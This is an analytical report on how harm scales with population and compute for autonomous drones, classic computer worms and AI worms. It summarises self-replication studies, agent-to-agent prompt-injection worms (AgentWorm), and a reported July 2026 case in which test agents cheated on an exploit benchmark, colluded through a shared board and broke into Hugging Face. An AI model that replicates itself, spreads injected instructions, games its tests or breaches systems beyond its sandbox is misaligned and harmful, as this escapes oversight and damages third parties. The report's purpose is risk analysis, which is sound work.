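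where S is the stock of drones, P is the number of pilots and r is the number of drones each pilot can fly during the attack. If one person can start any number of drones and leave them to it, r is no longer a real limit and launches equal S. Adding pilots then makes no difference, and the factory sets the toll, much as computing power can for software agents.

### How autonomous the drones are

Few drones in Ukraine had reached that stage by autumn 2026. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly 2 million built that year. CSIS found no system in use that handled every step from finding a target to striking it.

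Later reports describe a few exceptions. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) discusses the V2U, a Russian drone reportedly in use since early 2025. Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage found a small computer capable of running target-selection software. Drones recovered late that year had no equipment for communicating with an operator. This suggests that the V2U picks its own targets, though a record of it doing so would be stronger evidence.

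The same article describes a July 2026 strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose the exact point to hit. That month Ukraine's former defence minister said his country had used a drone in occupied Crimea that selected targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it. No reliable counts exist of AI-guided drones of any kind, but they seem to be a small share of the millions of drones used.

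Ukraine's rules require a person to verify the target. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they mean the ability to switch a weapon off or restrict its targets, and do not insist that a person approve each strike. Ukraine's defence ministry says its units use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, and it wants to equip every front-line drone with them. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

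One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects drones to still need operators in the medium term. He thinks a person should first guide a drone to the right area, because one that makes an error on a long flight could attack civilians or its own side.

### Russell's argument about scalable weapons

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that the main danger of autonomous weapons is their scalability. In the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), he calls weapons scalable if adding more of them is enough to increase their effect. Kalashnikov rifles are not scalable, because a million rifles need a million soldiers, who need food, transport and pay. Autonomous weapons would need almost none of that. Russell told Crowder (2017) that they become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

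The argument also relies on the weapons being small and cheap. Synced (2017) reports Russell's estimate that each drone would cost $20 to $50 and that one truckload would be enough to wipe out a medium-sized city. The World Economic Forum (2022) says that special-purpose chips could shrink such weapons to a few centimetres across, so that a million would fit in a shipping container.

Jajcay puts the materials for an FPV flight at about $500, so a million real drones would cost $500 million instead of $20 million to $50 million. That would stop most terrorist groups but not a state, since Ukraine signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026. Production is also a weaker obstacle than it was in 2017, because a million FPV drones will be about six weeks of Ukraine's output if it meets its 2026 plan.

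Range is a harder problem to solve. The pilots Jajcay describes worked up to 10 kilometres from their targets, so an attacker would have to bring the drones close to a city before launching them. In comments republished by Afflictor, Russell accepts that physics limits the range, speed and payload of small drones, but he still expects them to be deadly in large numbers. Smuggling a container of drones into a city would solve the range problem, but the drones would then all be in one place for the police to find.

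Drones are unreliable too. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received could not take off, and in about 10% of flights the drone reached its target but did not explode. Better manufacturing could fix much of this, but bad weather would be harder to overcome.

Countermeasures are the main reason to doubt that harm would grow in proportion to the number of drones. Jamming doesn't stop a drone that has no radio link, but defenders can still shoot it down. Ukrainian drones brought down more than 32,000 Russian drones in 2025.

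The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that long-range drones had hit rates of 40 to 50% when Russia launched 100 to 200 a day. The rate fell to about 5% in some large attacks and some that went deep into Ukraine. A raid of 150 drones would score about 68 hits at a 45% rate, but matching that at 5% would take about 1,350 drones. Distance may explain part of the difference, as may defenders' preparation for the largest raids. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, Russell said that people might develop electromagnetic weapons or send up their own drones, but he seemed doubtful that these would be enough.

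At the Ukrainian rate of 27 hits per 100 drones, with about one hit in five killing or seriously wounding a soldier, a million FPV drones would cause roughly 57,000 such casualties. An attack on unprepared civilians could kill or seriously wound many more people per drone, because soldiers have jammers, trenches and nets, and many of the hits were on vehicles or equipment. Russell's argument about scalability seems right about the number of operators, but his estimate of what one truckload could do far exceeds anything seen in the war.

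### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 drones and 500 pilots. Each pilot can fly 20 drones before the attack ends, so together they can launch 10,000. Suppose also that every second drone kills one person, and that the attack can kill at most half of the civilians in range because the rest find shelter. The table gives the toll for towns of different sizes.

| Civilians in range | Most the attack could kill | Deaths with 500 pilots | Deaths with no pilot limit |
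|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 80,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 160,000 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 320,000 | 160,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

With pilots, the toll is 5,000 in every row, so doubling the population does not change it and alpha is 0. Doubling the stock of drones would not change the toll either, because the pilots could not fly the extra drones.

Without the pilot limit, going from 40,000 to 80,000 civilians doubles the toll, because the attacker has more drones than it can use. Going from 80,000 to 160,000 raises the toll by only a quarter, for an alpha of about 0.32, because the attacker runs out of drones once the town exceeds 100,000 civilians. Above that size, alpha is 0 again, and more drones would mean more deaths in the two largest towns.

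Autonomy therefore raises the toll tenfold in the larger towns, and the toll stops growing at a population of 100,000 instead of 10,000. The example assumes that the hit rate doesn't fall as more drones arrive. If defenders could stop most of a large attack, the tolls in the last column would be lower, and building more drones would add fewer deaths than the size of the stock alone suggests.

Population density affects the death toll from drones less than it did the toll from bombs. A drone that targets one person kills one person no matter how crowded the streets are, as long as it can find someone before its battery runs out.

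## The Code Red and Slammer computer worms

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine across a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. The attacker releases one copy, and each infected machine then searches for others to infect. A worm is self-propagating, like influenza, but the population at risk is machines. A machine, or host, is vulnerable to a worm if it runs software with the flaw that the worm exploits, nobody has installed the fix, and the worm can reach it over the network.

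### Code Red in July 2001

In June 2001 the security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a fix eight days later. On 19 July a worm called Code Red used the flaw to spread around the world. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 machines infected in less than 14 hours. They did this mainly by watching a block of addresses that made up 1/256 of the Internet and recording which machines tried to infect it. At its peak, the worm infected about 2,000 more machines every minute.

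A version of Code Red that appeared a week earlier had spread slowly. Its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. New copies therefore mostly tried machines that were already infected or could not be infected. The two versions exploited the same flaw in the same population, and Moore and colleagues found that they differed only in how the generator started. A large vulnerable population raises the toll only if new copies can find vulnerable machines that are not yet infected.

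### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the spread of the second version. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, a the share of them that the worm has infected, and K the number that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, a share a of the vulnerable machines that each copy finds already have it, so each copy infects only K × (1 − a) new machines per hour. There are N × a copies at work. The number of new infections in a short time dt is therefore

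N da = (N × a) × K × (1 − a) dt

Dividing both sides by N and dt gives

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

While the infected fraction a is small, the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/K hours. Growth slows as uninfected machines become scarce and a approaches 1. Staniford and colleagues found that a K of 1.8 per hour fitted the July outbreak well, which means a doubling time of about 23 minutes.

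They remark that the speed depends only on K and "not at all on the number of machines". But K itself depends on N if the worm picks addresses at random. The Internet of the time had 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so each attempt had a chance of N/2^32 of reaching a vulnerable machine. For a worm that tries s addresses per second, K per second is

K = s × N / 2^32

*On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies* (Zou, Towsley and Gong, 2006) derives this formula. For Code Red, it uses 358 attempts per minute and 360,000 vulnerable machines, which gives a K of 1.8 per hour, the same as the fitted value. However, Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 attempts per second, which would make K about 3.3 per hour, so the formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of s.

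### Slammer's doubling time

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had released a patch for the previous summer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* gives as a lower bound. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

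Code Red had to wait for each address to reply or time out. Slammer fitted into a single small packet and didn't wait for replies, so an infected machine could try about 4,000 addresses per second on average. With an s of 4,000 and an N of 75,000,

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second

and the doubling time is 0.69/0.07, or about 10 seconds. That is close to the measured 8.5 seconds. The remaining gap would disappear if there were about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which is plausible because 75,000 is a lower bound.

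The formula may fit Slammer less closely than the 8.5-second doubling time suggests. Moore and colleagues equate that time with each copy infecting seven machines per minute. In the growth equation, seven per minute gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds, and 8.5 seconds is how long the number of infected machines takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. Their doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red has the same problem, since the K of 1.6 per hour in the Code Red paper implies about 26 minutes. If seven per minute is the more reliable measurement, Slammer spread about 1.7 times as fast as the formula predicts. That would still be a fair result for a formula with only two inputs, one of which is a lower bound.

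### How a larger population speeds up a worm

With a larger N, a worm can infect more machines and infects them faster. The table applies the growth equation to a worm that starts on one machine and tries 4,000 addresses per second, assuming the network can carry all the traffic.

| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% | Machines infected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 37 seconds | 11 minutes | 18,000 |
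| 75,000 | 10 seconds | 3.2 minutes | 67,500 |
| 150,000 | 5 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 135,000 |

The number of addresses is fixed, so doubling the number of vulnerable machines doubles the chance that each of a worm's random attempts finds one. This is density-dependent transmission, which is rare in human diseases.

The final toll still grows in proportion to N, for an alpha of 1, because a worm that nobody stops eventually infects nearly every vulnerable machine, whatever the population's size. Alpha can be much higher if someone stops the worm early. Suppose a worm as fast as Code Red starts on one machine, and network operators block it everywhere after five hours. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, it would have infected about 7,900. With 720,000, K would be 3.6 per hour instead of 1.8, and it would have infected about 712,000. Doubling the population would multiply the toll by 90, for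 an alpha of about 6.5.

Alpha is this high only if the block comes at the right time. A block after one hour would keep both tolls tiny, and by ten hours both worms would have infected nearly every computer they could.

### When the network links filled up

Slammer soon produced more traffic than the network could carry. If all 75,000 infected machines had kept trying 4,000 addresses per second, they would have made 300 million attempts per second. The total levelled off after about three minutes at a little over 55 million per second, because many infected machines shared the same links. As Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), later infections added less to the growth because they competed with earlier ones for bandwidth.

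We can see the effect of this limit by replacing s × N × a, the total number of attempts per second, with a fixed number R:

da/dt = (R / 2^32) × (1 − a)

At a total of 55 million scans per second, the uninfected share of vulnerable machines falls by about 1.3% per second, whether there are 75,000 of them or 750,000. Network capacity limited Slammer's speed at this stage, even though each infected computer had joined the attack.

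Congested network links did not reduce the number of machines Slammer eventually infected. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. The congestion would have protected many machines only if defenders had responded within the first few minutes. It also caused most of the disruption, because it cut off uninfected machines at the same sites as infected ones.

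### Which machines count

N in the growth equation counts only vulnerable machines. Zou and colleagues use 360,000 for Code Red, although millions of Windows web servers were online that day. Connecting another million machines without the flaw would not have changed the toll or the speed, because a worm that tries random addresses wastes an attempt on an immune machine just as it does on an unused address. In an epidemic, by contrast, adding immune people to a crowd can slow the disease by taking up some of the infected people's contacts.

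The number of machines that share a flaw depends heavily on how many run the same software. Staniford and colleagues cite a count of 12.6 million web servers and estimate that a new, unfixed flaw in Microsoft's server software would affect about 26% of them, or roughly 3 million. A worm that exploited such a flaw and attempted infections at the same rate as Code Red could therefore have infected about nine times as many machines as Code Red did, and the number infected would have doubled in under three minutes.

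If those servers had been split evenly between two unrelated programs, a flaw in one would have exposed half as many machines, and the number infected would have taken twice as long to double. But attackers would have had two programs to search for flaws. Variety also gives less protection against fast worms. Moore and colleagues note that populations of fewer than about 20,000 vulnerable machines had seemed too sparse for a worm to spread by random searching, and that Slammer's speed ended that protection.

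Installing fixes likewise lowers both the toll and the speed. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July, as its author had programmed it to, and resumed on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of about 0.7 per hour to the second outbreak and inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of the July level. Direct measurements suggest a smaller drop. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, or 77% of the July count, and found in a survey that owners had fixed only about a third of the machines before that day. Some internet providers had blocked web traffic to slow the worm, which could have lowered K without fixing any machines.

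Many owners probably did not know they were at risk. The number of infected machines rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many were office computers running a web server without their users' knowledge. By 14 August, owners had fixed 66% of the machines Code Red had infected in Britain but 13% of those in China.

Infected machines are also easy to miscount. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so the same machine can be counted many times. Counting addresses can also undercount machines, because several behind one router can share an address.

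### WannaCry and NotPetya

Many vulnerable machines are behind firewalls, which block unwanted traffic from outside. When a worm spreads inside an organisation's own network, the number of vulnerable machines in the world can matter less than how they are connected. Suppose 100,000 machines are vulnerable, and the worm gets into one network but cannot leave it. It can infect at most 100 machines if each network contains 100, and at most 10,000 if each contains 10,000. Adding networks of the same size would not change the toll of one break-in, so alpha would be 0, but making each network larger would raise the toll in proportion.

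WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017 and spread to more than 150 countries, according to Business Matters. It encrypted files on infected machines and demanded a ransom. It used a flaw in the Windows feature that lets machines on a network share files, so one infected computer could endanger others in the same office. *The National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*, a summary by the law firm Penningtons, reports that every infected organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Microsoft had released a fix for Windows 7 in March.

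NotPetya followed in June 2017 and depended even more on connections. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. Once inside a company, it spread partly through the same Windows flaw and partly by reusing login details it found on infected machines. It could therefore infect a patched machine that accepted login details stolen from an unpatched one. A count of unpatched machines would have missed many of the machines NotPetya could infect. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of its computer network.

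### From infected machines to harm to people

The number of infected machines is a poor measure of harm to people, because the harm depends on what people were using the machines and their networks for. Slammer probably infected far fewer machines than Code Red, and its code contained nothing designed to do damage. But its traffic disrupted emergency call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and some airlines cancelled flights.

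According to Digital Health, WannaCry affected 81 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 603 primary-care organisations. The National Audit Office's *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) covers trusts that the attack disrupted as well as those it infected. Five trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals. NHS England estimated that about 19,500 appointments were cancelled, including at least 139 for patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer. It did not plan to establish the exact number of cancellations.

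Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared hospital records from the week of the attack with a normal baseline. They found no significant change in total activity across all trusts, but infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day, and their emergency admissions fell by 4%. Emergency admissions across all trusts were 1% higher than normal, so other hospitals may have treated some patients whom the infected ones could not. If so, an attack that hit every hospital in a region at once could do more harm per hospital than one that left some working.

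It is unclear whether the attack killed anyone. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of a different question, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. This is weak evidence that the attack caused deaths, because the index covers a whole year and the worst disruption lasted about a week. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised their death rates.

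## AI worms that run on captured machines

Code Red and Slammer needed almost no computing power, because each infected machine only had to send the same short program to one address after another. A worm that uses an AI model to plan each attack needs much more, because it has to run the model. If the attacker pays for that computing power, the harm is capacity-limited, like a bombing raid. But the worm can also take over machines powerful enough to run the model, and each of those lets it attack more machines.

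In the formula toll = min(k × C, f × N), part of the worm's capacity, C, would then come from its victims, so C could grow with the toll.

The term "AI worm" can mean a program that copies a whole AI model to new machines. The model's files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and the new machine usually needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The term is also used for a message that spreads between AI agents that are already running. This kind of worm needs no new hardware because it uses computing power the agents' owners already pay for.

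Researchers began testing whether models could copy themselves several years ago. An early report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called the ability to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to new obstacles "autonomous replication and adaptation". In 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black and colleagues, tested five leading models on the separate steps of self-replication. The models succeeded at many steps but did not yet pose a credible threat. In 2026, two groups tested whether models could break into machines and copy themselves onto them in one continuous process.

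### A worm in a network of 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released the worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human directing the worm.

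On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies kept trying the same machines until one succeeded.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer's infections doubled every few seconds. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the worm having to send the model hundreds of requests for each target. Faster hardware and more efficient models would shorten that time.

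The worm also had a way to spread to machines too weak to run a model. A copy on a weak machine could send its questions to a captured machine with a GPU and act on the answers. But the 15 main runs did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power, because they all used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network for the worm's reasoning.

Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up the model and launch a new copy on the network's five GPU machines, after giving it full access to them. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. The success rate was 94% when the new copy could rely on a model running elsewhere.

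### Growth with captured computing power

In the main runs, the number of infected machines at first grew roughly linearly, although we would expect exponential growth if every copy added to the worm's capacity. The shared pool may explain part of this, because it could handle only about ten model requests at a time for each run, however many machines the worm had captured. The small network and a few hard-to-infect targets could also have slowed the growth.

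A simple model shows how much captured GPUs could matter. Suppose one GPU supports one new infection per day, and the attacker starts with one GPU and an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. If a share g of the infected machines each adds a GPU, the number of infected machines, I, grows by 1 + g × I per day. After t days it is

I = (e^(g × t) − 1) / g

With a g of 0, only the attacker's own GPU does the work, and I is simply t.

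| Share of infected machines that add a GPU | Infected after 30 days | Infected after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 1% | 35 | 82 |
| 10% | 191 | about 4,000 |

In the Toronto network, 15% of the machines had GPUs, and the worm could set up its model on about 69% of those, so g was about 10%. In many real networks, a smaller share of machines probably have suitable GPUs. If g were 1%, the attacker's own GPU would still account for most of the first month's infections, so the attack would be close to capacity-limited.

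In this model, doubling the number of vulnerable machines does not change the toll as long as uninfected machines are plentiful, so alpha is 0. If nobody stops the worm, alpha is 1, as it was for Code Red.

More machines are also vulnerable to a worm like this than to an older one. Code Red relied on a single flaw, but the Toronto worm used many kinds of weakness, including outdated software and poor passwords, so fixing one flaw would protect fewer machines from it. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against flaws that became public after its model was trained, because the researchers gave it access to published descriptions of them.

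### Copying the whole model at each step

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into a server, install a copy of a model there and start it. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model carrying out the attack | Released | Successful runs | Success rate |
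|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The highest success rate rose from 6% to 81% across models released nine months apart. Only the Qwen models copied themselves in these tests. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and cannot access their own files, so they installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude could break in and set up another company's model.

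Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, without human help. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working and could have attacked another machine.

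### How many copies in twelve hours

If every copy made another every 54 minutes and none failed, the number of copies would double 13.4 times in twelve hours. One copy would become about 11,000.

Palisade's public simulator gives a similar number. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Claude Opus, based on the measured times and success rates and assuming an unlimited supply of targets.

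The result depends heavily on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + p every 54 minutes instead of doubling.

| Success rate per attempt | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 11,000 |
| 81% | about 2,800 |
| 33% | about 47 |
| 19% | about 10 |
| 6% | about 2 |

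At an 81% success rate, a worm would reach 13,000 copies in twelve hours if each attempt took about 45 minutes. That is plausible, since Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. But the projection also holds only if every copy is as capable as Opus. The copies that Opus installed were Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

The number of available targets also limits the worm's spread. Suppose only 1,000 machines are reachable, vulnerable and able to run the model. Even if every attempt succeeded, the worm would start running short of targets after about nine hours, and its growth would level off as Code Red's did. With 2,000 such machines, this would happen roughly one doubling, or 54 minutes, later.

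The effect of population size therefore depends on when defenders respond. If they stopped the worm after six hours, it would have made about 100 copies whether there were 1,000 vulnerable machines or 2,000, so alpha would be close to 0. If they stopped it after a day, it would have infected nearly all the machines in either case, so alpha would be 1. This assumes that finding a target takes no time. If the worm had to search at random, it would also spread faster when there were more vulnerable machines, as Code Red did.

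### How many machines could run the model

None of these studies estimates how many reachable and vulnerable machines could run a capable model. Guan and colleagues give a very loose upper bound. They calculate from chip sales and prices that Nvidia shipped about 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory for the Toronto worm's model.

Most of those GPUs are probably out of an attacker's reach, and many share a server with others. If one in 10,000 were in its own reachable and vulnerable machine, 1,500 to 2,000 machines would be at risk. At one in 100, the number would be 150,000 to 200,000. Air and colleagues think finding suitable GPU servers is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory.

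A recent outbreak of ordinary malware gives a rough idea of how many AI-related servers are exposed. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes PoeLLM, which researchers have tracked since April 2026. The malware mined cryptocurrency and used infected servers to search for more victims. Most of those servers seemed to be running AI software, but the article does not describe an AI model directing the malware's spread.

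PoeLLM suggests that at least a few thousand servers with AI software were vulnerable to a single campaign. But some of that software only passes requests to a model running elsewhere, so many of the servers may have had no large GPU. The count is therefore weak evidence of how many machines could run a worm's model.

Consumer devices are far more numerous but have little computing power. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on self-copying models that do not need a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that researchers ran one model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

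According to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news article, Anthropic also estimated what a worm could gain from a very large number of such devices. Its example was Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that included many TV boxes. A network of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but its total computing power would equal that of at most about 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU.

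Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s at $5 to $8 per hour, so an attacker could rent 40 H100s for $100 to $160 per hour. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of how much harm such a worm could do. But the copies would be spread across many homes and would be much harder to shut down than 40 rented GPUs.

The models that fit on these devices also cannot yet complete the whole process. In a simplified test on eight simulated Android devices, the model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. No other open-weight model in the test completed the process without GLM-5.2's help. A smaller model could set itself up on most of the hardware types that Anthropic tried, but Volný reports that this took 28 to 51 hours.

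A self-copying agent might also pay for computing power. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described the threat of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes how a worm might earn money by selling its services on a freelancing site. Earnings would then limit the number of copies, and the agents could keep multiplying after they ran out of machines to break into.

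### Messages that spread between agents

A worm can avoid the shortage of GPUs by spreading as a message between agents that are already running. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in *AgentWorm*, using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents that has more than 40,000 active copies. In their attack, a message leads an agent to save harmful instructions in its own settings and then pass them on to other agents it talks to.

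Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on an isolated test system, using OpenClaw agents based on five AI models. The full cycle of infection, harmful action and onward spread succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant.

To project the spread among 40,000 agents, the paper assumes that each infected agent meets five others per round. Multiplying by the success rates gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 to 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent per round. The paper calls this number R0, but R0 usually counts new infections over the whole duration of an infection, which can last many rounds here. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per round, the paper estimates that each infected agent infects 21 to 32 others over that whole duration.

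Agents can catch the infection again after a clean-up, so the number infected settles at a steady level. If owners clean up a share c of infected agents per round, and R is the number of new infections per round, the share infected in the long run is

share infected = 1 − ln(1 / (1 − c)) / ln(1 + R)

At a clean-up rate of 5%, 95 to 97% of all agents would be infected. Even at 50%, 37 to 58% would be. The formula for this share does not include the total number of agents, so the number infected grows in proportion to the total (alpha is 1). For example, with an R of 2.0 and a clean-up rate of 5%, about 38,000 of 40,000 agents would be infected, or 76,000 of 80,000.

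The result depends on the assumption of five contacts per round. With one contact per round, the infection dies out at the average success rate and a clean-up rate of 50%. In the model, every agent is also equally likely to meet any other. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry a lot of other messages and people may notice suspicious requests.

The instructions can also become less effective as agents pass them on. In tests of up to five steps, chains averaged 4.1 to 4.8 steps when agents shared a link or an add-on that contained the instructions. They averaged 3.0 when agents had to repeat the instructions in their own text, because the wording became vaguer with each step.

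OpenClaw already has a setting that stopped the spread completely in the tests. It confines an agent's tools to a sealed-off environment, so changes to the agent's configuration do not last. But none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had the setting switched on. Those files may not represent all 40,000 agents, but they suggest that most owners leave it off.

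*Agent Smith* (2024) simulated the spread of a single harmful image among up to a million agents. Wang and Saxena calculated in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel read by ten agents, even if those agents used the most resistant leading AI model in a published test. In the simplest model of spread, an outbreak in a channel with ten readers grows if slightly more than one attack in ten succeeds. Large shared channels could therefore offset much of the gain from making each agent harder to fool.

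### Defences and real networks

Guan and colleagues made the attackers' task easier by giving every machine in the Toronto network at least one weakness, installing no defensive software and letting every machine reach every other. In a company's real network, many machines would have no weakness the worm could use, and internal barriers would limit how far it could travel. As a result, fewer machines would be at risk, and the worm would use more of its computing power on failed attacks.

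Air and colleagues told their models which server to attack and put a single, fairly simple flaw in that server. The server also stored login details that led to full control of the machine, which they say is rare in practice. The 54 minutes per copy therefore exclude the time needed to find a target and some of the work of breaking into it.

Moving the model also takes time. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Transfers that large are also easy to notice. According to TechRadar, Anthropic thinks AI worms face a trade-off between spreading fast and staying hidden, which helps defenders.

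Defenders would still have to act quickly. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is its success rate multiplied by the number of attempts it gets before someone removes it. With a success rate of 33%, the number of copies keeps growing if each one survives for more than three attempts, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. That would allow nearly 270 attempts and about 90 new copies, if there were enough targets. Defenders may detect this kind of attack sooner, though, because ordinary intrusions rarely involve moving 100 gigabytes onto a new machine.

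Removing most copies of a worm may not stop it. In one run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their results, the worm spread rapidly after finding a file of administrator passwords that they had included by accident. After 80 hours they shut down every copy they could find but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again.

TechRadar reported in October 2026 that self-replicating AI was not yet a reality, although Anthropic thought it could become feasible by the end of the year. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. Agents can do that without copying themselves. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on their developer's computing power.

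## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and harm limited by compute

In July 2026, a group of about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the size of the attack depended on how many agents OpenAI had launched, not on how many organisations there were to attack. The harm was therefore capacity-limited, and compute limited it as the supply of bombs limits a bombing campaign. The world's stock of compute is growing much faster than its population, so the toll of such an attack could rise many times over while the population hardly changes.

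### What the agents did

OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion in August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, gives an outside view based on six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used other AI agents for much of the analysis. They warn that some errors probably remain.

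The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own sealed-off environment, and disabled some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. Some tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Many agents that got one of these unsolved tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

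On 8 July some agents found they could leave notes for one another in a shared system that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

The agents then found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online. On 11 July they began reading files on the company's servers, and within a day they had administrator-level control over parts of its systems. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions. The toll here is best measured in breached organisations. Hugging Face was the main one, although the agents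 also got into a few accounts and systems belonging to users of other companies.

### What set the number of attackers

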